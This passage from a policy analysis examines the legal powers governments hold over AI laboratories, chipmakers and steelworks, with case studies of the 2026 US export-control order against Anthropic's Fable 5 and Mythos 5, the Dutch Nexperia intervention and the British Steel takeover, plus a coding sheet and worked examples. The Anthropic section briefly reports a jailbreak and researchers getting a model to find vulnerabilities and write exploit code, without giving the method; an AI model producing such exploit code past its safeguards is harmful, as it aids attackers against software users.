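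The ruling makes it legally doubtful that a president could seize an AI laboratory by order alone, but a court might rule too late to undo the effects of a seizure. Truman's government had formal possession of the mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court decided, and it could return them afterwards. A government that held a laboratory for that long could copy the weights in the first few days, and no court could be sure of recovering every copy.

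One power to take industrial property survived. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order articles or materials for the armed forces and take possession of a plant, mine or other facility if its owner refuses to supply them. Congress had factories in mind, and whether a data centre that trains a model produces "articles or materials" is at best an open question.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This makes taking property more expensive but does not prevent it, and the owner usually sues for the money afterwards. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so a laboratory would have a strong claim if the government took its unpublished weights. The amount would be hard to settle, because the developer would still have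 a working model if the government only copied the weights, but the model's value could collapse if the government let the copy leak.

The government does not have to compensate everyone who loses from its orders. During the First World War it requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output for a year, and a firm with a contract to buy some of that steel got no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the firm's contract without taking it. Customers who lost their chip time to a government order would probably not be compensated either. They could not easily sue the cloud company, because the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for following a rated order.

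### Export control letters and emergency economic powers

American law gives the government much firmer powers to forbid things. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for exports that threaten national security. It normally does this by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can also send an *"is informed" letter* to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for certain products, users or destinations.

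Such a letter has three features that a government would want in a crisis. It takes effect as soon as the company receives it. It can cover a product that is not on the published list of controlled goods. A company also has little chance of getting a court to suspend it, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from the ordinary statute on judicial review. The company could still argue that the letter is unconstitutional.

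Export law also applies inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as an export. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June 2026 directive to Anthropic covered foreign nationals living in the country as well as users abroad.

A government can also use a power to deny as leverage on other matters. For example, an official can offer to grant an export licence only if the company first submits its model for testing or changes its safeguards. This is bargaining rather than a power to direct, because the company can decline and give up the foreign sales, though a company with most of its customers abroad may have little practical choice.

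The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies after the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad. It allows the government to block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Its power to "direct and compel" also concerns transactions with a foreign interest, so it would not cover an order to an American laboratory to train a model for the army. The act also has an exception for "informational materials". Courts relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a developer might use it to defend a model with published weights.

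In February 2026 the Supreme Court read this act more narrowly, holding that it did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point to a part of the ruling that three justices joined. Those justices saw no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency or national security laws, and treated a lack of historical precedent as a sign that the president had gone too far. Lower courts need not follow that part, because three justices are not a majority. But its reasoning would weaken the case of a government that wanted to use a 1950 statute to retrain a language model. It poses less risk to ordinary sanctions and export licences, which have decades of precedent.

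### China's mobilisation and intelligence laws

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, is much broader than anything in current American law. Under Article 8, the standing committee of the national legislature decides on general or partial mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, Article 9 lets the government and the Central Military Commission act before the committee decides, as long as they report to it at the same time.

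Once mobilisation begins, the state can requisition "civilian resources" if its own reserves are not enough. Article 54 defines these broadly, as materials that organisations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. AI chips in a private data centre almost certainly qualify. Under Article 55, every organisation and individual must accept a lawful requisition. The military states what it needs, and local governments collect the property and issue receipts. They must return it after use and compensate owners for direct losses. Under other provisions, designated companies must switch to military production, and the state can control sectors such as telecommunications and information networks.

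The law can also require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform "defence service", with some exemptions. This service includes support for military operations, which might cover the work of an engineer who keeps a computing cluster running. An official can order the engineer to report for work but would struggle to tell whether a failure to improve a model was honest or deliberate.

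These powers apply only in a war or something close to it, so an analyst should not count them as powers over Alibaba's chips in an ordinary year. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 has no such condition. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help.

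American officials have often cited Article 7 as proof that any Chinese company must hand over whatever the state wants. Murray Scot Tanner, writing for Lawfare in 2017, also read the law as creating firm duties for companies and citizens. Huawei disputed this. Its Chinese lawyers told the US communications regulator in 2018 that no Chinese law allowed the authorities to make a manufacturer build secret access into its equipment. They could point to the words "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The law also doesn't specify what help a company must give or set a penalty for simply failing to help, though it does set penalties for obstructing intelligence work.

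Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, thought that Huawei's lawyers had missed the main question, which is whether any court or other institution would protect a company that refused. He saw no reason to expect one to. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center argued in 2024 that foreign commentators exaggerate what Article 7 says. He also argued that the text matters less than people in the debate assume, because the authorities have other ways to get cooperation.

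Clarke and Daum's argument is more convincing, and it makes Article 7 weak evidence for either side. If officials can obtain help without the article, its existence adds little to a company's exposure and its limits offer little protection. The article also concerns intelligence work, so its wording suits a demand for user data or for help with a cyber operation, but not an order to give the army 50,000 chips for a year.

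### If every state can command every company

Nearly every state has some powers of this kind. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. France's defence code lets the state requisition people, goods and services. Counting such powers in full would credit each company's capability to the states where it had built its data centres, leaving no private capability to compare.

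Some capability would also be counted more than once. Germany could requisition an American company's data centre in Frankfurt, and the United States could forbid the company to run certain models there. Counting both powers in full would credit the same chips to both governments and none to the company that bought them.

Defenders of the command criterion can reply that these powers differ greatly in what they cover, how fast they work, whether a court can stop them, and how much they depend on the company's staff.

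| Power | Scope | Speed | Courts | Need for the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rated order | Probably chip time, and perhaps a model on its existing terms | Days or weeks | Can suspend it | High |
| "Is informed" letter | Exports and foreign users | Immediate | Little review | Low, since the company only has to stop |
| Chinese wartime requisition | Nearly all property | Fast once mobilisation begins | Unlikely to intervene | High, though the state can call people up |
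| Article 7 | Help with intelligence work | No set time | Unlikely to intervene | Depends on the help |

These differences rebut the claim that the criterion cannot tell one company or country from another, but they are hard to turn into a number. Suppose an analyst scores the rated order from 0 to 1 on each feature and gives it 0.8 for scope, 0.6 for speed, 0.4 for its chances in court and 0.2 for independence from staff. Tarn, the hypothetical company used earlier, has 100,000 chips. Averaging the scores gives 0.5, which would credit the state with 50,000 of those chips. Using the lowest score, on the assumption that an order is only as effective as its weakest feature, would credit it with 20,000. Multiplying the scores would credit it with 3,840. Nothing in the law favours any of these methods, so a single "command share" would mostly reflect the analyst's choice of formula.

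The criterion works better if the analyst names a specific order and a deadline, then asks what the state could lawfully obtain by that date without the company's agreement. If the order is to stop serving foreign users within a day, the answer may be all 100,000 of Tarn's chips. If the order is to run the government's own programs within a month, the number of chips depends on Tarn's operators, the courts and money. At $3 per chip-hour, taking over every chip for 30 days would cost $216 million. A government with only $65 million to spend could take over about 30,000 chips, and the other 70,000 would go on serving Tarn's customers. If the order is to develop a better model against Tarn's will, the answer may well be no chips at all.

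Under this version of the criterion, capability still counts as private if the state could not obtain it in time without the company's consent. But the criterion no longer produces one total for a whole country. Each entry needs the order, the statute, the deadline and the date the power expires. In early December 2026, the power to issue rated orders in the United States was due to expire in less than a week.

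## Checking what governments obtained when they used those powers

Governments have used powers of this kind in at least three well-documented cases since 2025, so we can compare what each government ordered with what it got. The United States made Anthropic cut off users of two AI models. The Netherlands put a Chinese-owned chipmaker under supervision, and Britain took over the running of a Chinese-owned steelworks. Only the American case concerns AI, but the Dutch and British cases come closer to testing whether a state can make a company produce something.

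### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for cyber defence.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

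Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because such an order also covers foreign nationals inside the United States. If 10 million people in the country used a model and 3% of them were covered foreign nationals, 300,000 people the provider had to exclude could still log in. Business customers make it harder to exclude the right people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a customer's software may automatically send requests to a model on behalf of staff whom the provider cannot identify.

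The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Early press coverage linked the order to a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, published on X two days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead attributes the order to a report the government had learned of, in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

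The order achieved everything it demanded within hours. Its effect was also much wider than the government had asked for, because American users lost access too. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The shutdown had therefore apparently cut off parts of the US government as well.

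### Why the government withdrew the order

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had spent the past two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic describes more concretely what changed. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In addition, the company promised to:

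- give the government earlier access to its most capable models, with Anthropic staff on hand to help the testers;
- report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The government therefore used a power to deny as leverage to obtain things that only the company could provide, including new software. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

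Not everything on the list can be credited to the order, which probably sped up and extended cooperation that would have continued without it. Anthropic had been testing models with government agencies for nearly two years, and it describes the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent process set out in law. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to settle quickly.

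The effect may also have reached other laboratories. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company has more reason to comply with such a request when a competitor has just had to switch off its best product.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The order may have gone beyond what export law allows. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the "is informed" letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality.

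The export regulations call the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States a "deemed export". Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably qualify. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code, and the essay gives several reasons to doubt that this counts as a release. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. It also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

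The government's best reply concerns *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If a rival can reproduce much of a model this way, selling the model's answers begins to look like releasing the technology. The essay's comparison with object code weakens this argument, because the department did not treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release in that case.

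The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that it is prudent to stop a possible leak before settling the technical merits. This is a good argument for giving a government such a power, but it does not address the wording of the existing regulations, where the Harvard essay has the stronger case.

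The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later, much sooner than courts usually decide such questions. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. In the short run, the government's power to deny did not depend on whether it had read the law correctly. This case should be recorded as "formally exercised, legal basis disputed".

### Nexperia's head office and its Chinese factory

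Nexperia makes simple chips that cars need for functions such as headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. It is based in the Netherlands, but a Chinese company, Wingtech, owns it. Nexperia makes many of its wafers, the discs that carry unfinished chips, in Europe and sends most of them to a factory in Guangdong in southern China for assembly and testing.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used before, because the government was worried about serious failings in how the chipmaker Nexperia was run. He could now block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future in Europe or the European supply chain, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). For a year, Nexperia would need approval to move parts of the business, dismiss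 executives or make major strategic decisions (Saha, 2025). The order gave the minister only vetoes, so it allowed normal production to continue but did not require anyone to make chips.

A Dutch court went further than the minister. Members of Nexperia's board had gone to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. According to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the owner kept one share so that it could still attend shareholders' meetings and get information.

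The Dutch government (2025) stressed that it had not decided any of this, and the court said the minister's order played no part in its ruling. The court is also a state body, but it acted to protect the company under company law, and ministers could not tell it what to decide. An analyst should therefore credit the minister with the vetoes but not with the removal of the chief executive.

China responded within two weeks by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. The Chinese unit also told its employees to follow its own managers instead of the Dutch head office, and the head office later stopped sending it wafers. Carmakers that depended on the chips feared shortages. The Dutch authorities had ample power over the head office, but the finished chips were in a factory under the Chinese government's authority.

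Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that he wanted to restore relations between the two parts of Nexperia, and suggests that pressure from the car industry may have contributed. Deliveries had partly resumed by mid-December. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that reporting duties under the order stayed in force despite the suspension.

On 11 February 2026 Nexperia announced that the Enterprise Chamber had found valid grounds to doubt that the company had been properly managed. The court had ordered an investigation that would probably take several months, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026). The investigation also covers what Wingtech had done since October. The court kept its earlier measures in place, and Wingtech complained that it had still not regained its full shareholder rights.

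The vetoes in the Dutch order may have protected European production by stopping Zhang from moving machines or technology out of Europe, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The damage was easier to see, because using a law meant to keep goods available set off a dispute that made them scarcer.

China's export ban also used a power to deny, and it probably did more to change the other side's behaviour than the Dutch vetoes did. The Dutch minister backed down, but the ban did not restore Wingtech's control, because the ministry could not reverse the court's decision.

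The United States also had power over Nexperia. It had put Wingtech on a list of companies subject to export restrictions in December 2024. At the end of September 2025 it extended those restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms (Baker McKenzie, 2025), including Nexperia. Three governments could therefore interfere with the company without owning it. The Netherlands could veto decisions at its head office, China could stop shipments from its factory, and the United States could restrict its supply of American technology.

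### Taking over British Steel without buying it

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe in eastern England has Britain's last two operating blast furnaces. The Chinese group Jingye bought the company in 2020. In March 2025 it said it was losing £700,000 a day, turned down £500 million in government support and began consulting on closure. A blast furnace is difficult and expensive to restart once it cools, so the closure might have been permanent.

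The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) records that, on 28 March 2025, officials advised ministers not to intervene and saw no affordable way to keep making steel there. The business department told the auditors that it had neither the budget nor the legal power to intervene at that time. On 31 March, the department learned that orders of raw materials were being cancelled or diverted, which left only days of stock above the minimum. Ministers offered to buy the materials, but talks with Jingye, British Steel's owner, failed.

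The UK government recalled Parliament from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April, and Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* the same day. The Act gives ministers two main powers. A minister can direct a steel company to keep particular equipment in use, which can include hiring people, appointing managers and making payments. If the company disobeys, or might disobey, the minister can do anything with the equipment that the company could do, and can enter the site by force. The law treats the minister's actions as the company's own. Anyone who ignores a direction without a reasonable excuse risks up to two years in prison.

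Officials and their advisers from the accountancy firm EY were at Scunthorpe that evening. Jingye's representatives lost access to the site and the company's accounts so that the furnaces could be secured. British Steel announced new interim managers on 14 April, raw materials reached a nearby port on 15 April, and on 22 April the company said that it had secured both furnaces. Even so, on 25 April the works had only one day's supply of iron ore pellets above its minimum stock, and the ship carrying more arrived on 30 April.

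The government thus achieved its aim of keeping the furnaces going. By the end of January 2026 ministers had issued 17 instructions, but output had fallen short of the weekly plan almost every week, partly because of old equipment and years of poor maintenance. The company had identified 203 critical jobs to fill, and its permanent workforce grew from 3,683 to 4,052 over the same period.

The government also gave British Steel £359 million between 12 April 2025 and 31 January 2026, or about £1.2 million a day, nearly all of it for running costs such as wages, energy and raw materials. The Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) put the total at £555 million by 18 June. The money is legally a loan, but the National Audit Office doubted that the company could repay it.

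Jingye still held every share throughout this period. In a statement that AAP carried, the group complained that it had lost all its rights to control, manage and profit from the company. For 15 months, an ownership table would have listed the British government's stake in the steelworks as 0%, although its ministers could give binding orders to the managers and Jingye could not enter the site.

The government then decided that running the works was not enough. Directions under the 2025 act could only be used to keep existing equipment in continued and safe use, so they were unlikely to cover rebuilding the plant around a different kind of furnace. A second law allowed full nationalisation, and the government took British Steel into public ownership on 16 July 2026. A minister told the House of Commons that this was the only viable way forward, according to Westminster Brief's *British Steel*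 (2026).

Jingye had reportedly asked for around £1 billion in compensation, while the government had proposed less than £100 million, according to SteelOrbis' *UK government and Jingye at odds over British Steel compensation* (2026). In July the minister said that an independent valuer would decide the amount and that it could be nil. Jingye was still demanding compensation in late August.

Nationalisation did not solve the practical problems either. In September the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, found that the emergency law had gained time but that the company was still structurally unprofitable and the government had no credible plan for it. A change of ownership also does not enable a plant to make a product it has never made. In the Commons debate, a Liberal Democrat MP said engineering firms could not buy some specialist grades of steel in Britain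 because nobody makes them there.

A list of existing statutes can understate a government's command, as the British case shows. On 28 March 2025, such a list would have shown no usable power over British Steel. Britain already had a general emergency law, but it presumably did not cover the closure of one company's furnaces. Two weeks later the government could run the plant. A government with a secure majority in parliament may be able to create the power it needs in a day, but one without such a majority cannot count on this.

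### Is it easier to stop a company than to make it produce?

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nexperia | British Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control letter to one company | Goods Availability Act | New act that Parliament passed in a day |
| Time from order to effect | Hours | Vetoes applied at once | Officials on site the same day; furnaces secure after ten days |
| What the government wanted | No foreign users | The company and its supply chain to stay in Europe | Two furnaces to keep running |
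| What it got | No users at all, then a new safeguard and promises of cooperation | Vetoes in the Netherlands, but no control of the Chinese factory | Both furnaces running, but output below plan |
| How it ended | Lifted after 18 days | Suspended after 50 days, with court measures still in force in February 2026 | Nationalisation after 15 months |

Anthropic switched off the models faster than the British government took charge of the Scunthorpe steelworks, but both happened within a day. The cases differed more in what they required afterwards. Keeping the models off took no further work, but the British government had to find ore, staff and more than £1 million every day for the steelworks. The American order also caused losses, but these fell on Anthropic and its customers, while British taxpayers paid for the steelworks.

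The shutdown was less precise than the takeover. The American government wanted to exclude some users, but the shutdown cut off every user, whereas the British government could specify which furnaces to keep in use. The shutdown may also have been less effective than it seemed. Anthropic found that several other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration code. If so, the order removed one product from the market but left the worrying ability available elsewhere, including from a company that would have had no reason to obey the American government.

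An order to stop is reliable only if the company can still comply with it. Anthropic serves Fable from computers that it or its cloud partners control, so it could withdraw the model from everyone at once. If it had published the weights, users could have kept running their own copies. The order would also have been much less reliable against a company that had operations abroad and wanted to evade it.

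Whether a government could direct a company depended heavily on people, suppliers and sites. The British government could buy ore on the world market and appoint new managers, and the whole works was in England. The employees had good reason to cooperate because the takeover protected their jobs. The Dutch government lacked the most important of these advantages. It could influence the managers in the Netherlands but had no authority over the workers, equipment or customs officers in Guangdong.

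An AI company could resemble either of them. Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical company with 100,000 chips, moved 40,000 of them to a country on poor terms with Tarn's home government. An order from the home government to stop serving a model might still affect all 100,000 chips, because head office staff could withdraw the model everywhere. An order to run government programs would reliably cover only the 60,000 chips at home, and even those would depend on engineers staying at work and on the suppliers of electricity and spare parts.

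In some ways a data centre should be easier to take over than a steelworks. It does not need shiploads of ore, operators can restart it after a shutdown, and a finished model can keep working for a while without its developers. But AI researchers can find other jobs far more easily than most steelworkers in Scunthorpe, and many at American laboratories are foreign nationals. Keeping an existing model running is the closest equivalent to what Britain achieved. Making researchers produce a better one is more like ordering British Steel to make grades of steel it has never made.

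### How much three cases can prove

These cases show that three things are possible, and one clear example is enough to show each. A government can get an AI model switched off within hours without owning any of the company. It can run a large plant for more than a year while someone else holds all the shares. It can also have strong legal power over a company's head office and still be unable to get goods out of the company's foreign factory.

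These cases are much weaker evidence that stopping is generally easier than directing. They differ in country, industry, law and the attitude of the owner, so the type of order alone cannot explain the contrast. Anthropic, for example, obeyed at once, while Jingye wanted to close the furnaces. The Dutch order consisted of vetoes, so its disappointing result is not a failed attempt to direct production, though it does show the obstacles such an attempt would have faced.

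The sample is also skewed towards public confrontations. When a company quietly does what an official asks, there may be no order to find, which would make government direction look rarer and harder than it is. Governments may also never issue orders they expect to fail. Direction would then look easier than it is, because only the more promising attempts would be visible.

A better test would apply both kinds of order to the same company. The closest case is Anthropic in 2026, when the Pentagon failed to get it to drop two usage limits and, a few months later, the Commerce Department got two models switched off. But only the Commerce Department issued a binding order, because the Pentagon threatened to compel the company and then excluded it instead. None of these episodes involved a government ordering an unwilling laboratory to train a model, which is the kind of order that matters most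 for claims about future AI capability.

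## Coding the cases and testing how the totals change

A coding sheet is a table with one row per case and a fixed set of columns, so two people can fill it in separately and compare their answers cell by cell. The sheet below is new, and no statistical office or research group uses it. It combines the steps from the earlier sections and keeps ownership, funding and legal powers apart until the analyst has decided what to claim.

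The closest precedent is Epoch AI's database of chip clusters, which has separate fields for each cluster's owner, users and sector. A cluster can have several owners but only one sector, and most readers quote the sector. The database gives a sector for 473 of its 482 entries but names an owner for only 284. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese clusters to protect its sources, which probably explains much of the gap. For at least 189 clusters, therefore, readers cannot test which sector a different criterion would give.

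### The coding sheet

The table lists the cases across the top. "Unknown" means the fact exists but nobody has published it, while "none known" means there is no sign of such a right or payment. Confidence is high if the entry comes from a company filing, a law or a court order, medium if it comes from press reports or official announcements, and low if it is mostly inference. The dates apply to the ownership and contract entries. The legal powers are as of early December 2026.

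| | Intel | OpenAI | Anthropic | Lux | ByteDance unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and state | Whole company; United States | Models; United States | Models; United States | Cluster at Oak Ridge; United States | Beijing subsidiary with service licences; China |
| Date | 27 June 2026 | Early December 2026 | Early December 2026 | November 2026 | January 2023 |
| Look-through share | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | Unknown | 1% |
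| Votes the state can freely cast | None on ordinary matters; 5.8% in three exceptions | None | None | Not applicable | Probably 1% |
| Appointment and veto rights | None | None known | None | Not applicable | One director in three; appoints the head of censorship |
| Share of funding | 2% to 9% of capital spending | At most 1.5% of 2025 revenue | Probably at most 3% of revenue | Unknown | None known |
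| Usage terms | Makes some chips for government use | Pentagon contract; full terms not public | Excludes two military uses; Pentagon has barred the company | Department and companies share the time; split unknown | No known right to use models or chips |
| Power to direct | Probable, for chip orders | Untested | Threatened, never used | Yes, for the department's share of the time | Over content; over chips only after mobilisation |
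| Power to deny | Export licences | Export-control letter; not used | Exercised 12–30 June 2026; legal basis disputed | Yes, as host | Registration of AI services |
| Source | Company filings | Press and official announcements | Company filing and court rulings | Official announcements | Press report on the charter |
| Confidence | High, but the funding range depends on what counts | Medium; low on usage terms | High on rights, medium on funding | Medium on host, low on owner | Medium, but the evidence is old |

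### Why some cells are open to dispute

The government's stake in Intel could be entered as 9.9%, 7.1% or 5.8%, each with a good source. Intel (2025) announced it as 9.9%, while Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to 27 June, supports the two lower figures. The 7.1% figure includes 71 million escrowed shares that the government will get even without further payments, and Intel already counts these shares when it calculates its loss per share. The sheet uses 5.8% because the government cannot yet sell the escrowed shares and Intel does not count them as outstanding. For a claim about profit, 7.1% would also be reasonable.

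The funding cell is harder to fill in because Trump and Intel described the same $8.87 billion differently. Stan notes that Trump wrote on the day of the deal that the United States had paid nothing for the shares. Intel announced a purchase at $20.47 a share. A coder who enters the money both as a grant and as the price of the shares counts it twice.

Intel also gets public money for which the government receives no shares. Its June accounts include $8.8 billion of tax receivables, almost as much as the whole share deal. Most of these are claims for a tax credit on chip factories. In the first half of 2026, Intel received $167 million in government incentives for capital projects, or about 2% of the $7.6 billion it spent on plant and equipment. If the coder instead counts the $678 million of tax credit that Intel recorded in those months, the figure is about 9%.

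Turnout makes the votes cell harder to fill in. Intel (2026) reported that holders of 79% of its shares took part in the annual meeting in May, in person or by proxy. The government then held about 280 million shares, which were 5.6% of the total but would have been 7% of the votes at the meeting. It had promised to vote all of them with the board on ordinary matters, so the number it could freely cast on those matters was still zero.

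Confidence in the share count is high, but the deal may not be secure. Intel warned in 2025 that Congress, a court or the executive might later find the transaction unauthorised or void. If the shareholder lawsuit due for a hearing on 10 December led to such a finding, the entry could fall to 0%.

OpenAI's ownership entry is 0% because the 5% stake has only been proposed. Its funding entry is an upper limit, since the Pentagon's initial commitment was only about 0.015% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

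The American entries count only federal holdings. Public pension funds may well have bought Anthropic shares since the company's public offering in November, and a coder who counts local state investors in China should count these funds too.

Coders could disagree about whether the US government can direct Anthropic. "Threatened, never used" is a more accurate entry than "no", because the Pentagon never issued an order. A coder might enter "no" because the Pentagon failed to get the terms it wanted. The power to deny counts as "exercised" because the company obeyed, even though lawyers dispute the basis for that power.

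Coding Lux's sector as public would mean guessing its owner, because companies provided much of the money and may have kept title to the machine. Epoch AI's documentation uses Frontier, an older machine at the same laboratory, as its example of a complete entry. Frontier's sector is public because the Department of Energy owns it, but the shared site doesn't establish who owns Lux.

In the ByteDance column, the unit cell is the most likely to mislead, because entering "ByteDance" there would make the 1% look like a stake in the whole group. The date also matters because the company may have changed the charter since January 2023.

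### One hundred units under six rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can change a national total. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI capability, divided among five holders that are all subject to its laws:

- a state laboratory with 8 units;
- a machine with 4 units, half owned by the state and half by a company;
- a firm with 28 units, in which the state has a passive 10% stake;
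- a private laboratory with 40 units, which earns 2% of its revenue from defence contracts;
- a firm with 20 units, in which the state has a 1% golden share and a wholly state-owned fund has another 15%.

The table shows how many units each rule credits to the state.

| Holder | Majority ownership | Proportional ownership | 10% threshold | Board and veto rights | Funding | Power to deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
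| State laboratory (8) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half-owned machine (4) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 jointly | 2 | 4 |
| Firm with passive stake (28) | 0 | 2.8 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Laboratory with defence work (40) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Firm with golden share (20) | 0 | 3.2 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| State's total | 8 | 16 | 60 | 28, plus 4 jointly | 10.8 | 100 |

Under the majority ownership rule, the state gets all of a holder's units if it owns more than half of the holder, and otherwise none. The half-owned machine falls just short of this threshold and only the state laboratory qualifies, so the total is 8.

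Proportional ownership gives the state its percentage of each holder: 8 + (50% × 4) + (10% × 28) + (16% × 20) = 8 + 2 + 2.8 + 3.2 = 16. The 16% is the 1% golden share plus the fund's 15%, which counts in full because the state owns the whole fund.

With a 10% threshold, the state gets all the units of any holder in which it owns at least 10%, which gives a total of 8 + 4 + 28 + 20 = 60.

The rule for board and veto rights credits the state with 28 units, 8 from the laboratory and 20 from the firm in which it holds a golden share. This assumes that the golden share lets the state appoint directors and veto major decisions about the firm's AI. The state and the company can each block decisions about the half-owned machine, but neither can decide alone, so its 4 units go in a separate entry.

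The funding total also assumes that the state pays for all of its own laboratory and half of the shared machine, and that a laboratory's revenue is a fair guide to who pays for its work. The total is then 8 + 2 + (2% × 40) = 10.8.

The government can forbid any holder from serving certain users, so the power to deny covers every holder and the total is 8 + 4 + 28 + 40 + 20 = 100.

The private share of the same 100 units is therefore 92% under the majority-ownership test, 40% under the 10% threshold and 0% under the power-to-deny test. These differences come entirely from the choice of test, since the companies are the same in each case.

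A small change in the facts can affect the total very differently under each rule. If the firm with the passive stake issues a few new shares, diluting the state's stake from 10% to 9.9%, the threshold total drops from 60 to 32, while the proportional total hardly changes. If the state buys another 1% of the half-owned machine, the majority total rises from 8 to 12. If the golden share turns out to cover only a subsidiary that runs a news app, the total for board and veto rights falls from 28 to 8.

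Analysts can run these tests on real data by changing one entry at a time. If a single company accounts for most of the change in the totals, they should investigate it first. Here, the 40-unit laboratory deserves much more time than the ownership of a 4-unit machine.

### Discounting the power to command

The total of 100 for the power to deny is no guide to what the state could use. In a crisis, a government might want the 40-unit laboratory to run its work, and the laboratory might refuse. An analyst could estimate how much the government would get by multiplying three numbers:

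1. the laboratory's capability, 40 units;
2. the chance that a court lets the order stand, say 0.7;
3. the part of the capability that the government could use without the firm's cooperation if the order stood, say 0.5.

The result is 40 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 14 units.

The last two inputs are illustrative. Real ones would be hard to estimate because no court has ruled on such an order, and no government is known to have run a leading laboratory's systems against its will. If the chance of the order standing is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the usable part is between 0.2 and 0.8, the result is between 4 and about 29 units.

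Even with the right inputs, 14 is only an average. The government has a 70% chance of getting 20 units and a 30% chance of getting none. A ministry that needs at least 15 units for an urgent task might wrongly conclude from the average that it will not have enough, even though there is a 70% chance that it will.

Adding up discounted figures for several firms also hides the risk that all the orders fail together. Suppose the government gives the same order to the firm with 28 units, and the same inputs apply. The expected total for the two firms is 68 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 23.8. But one court ruling would probably settle both cases, leaving the government with either 34 units or none. Spreading the order across more firms would not much reduce the risk of getting nothing.

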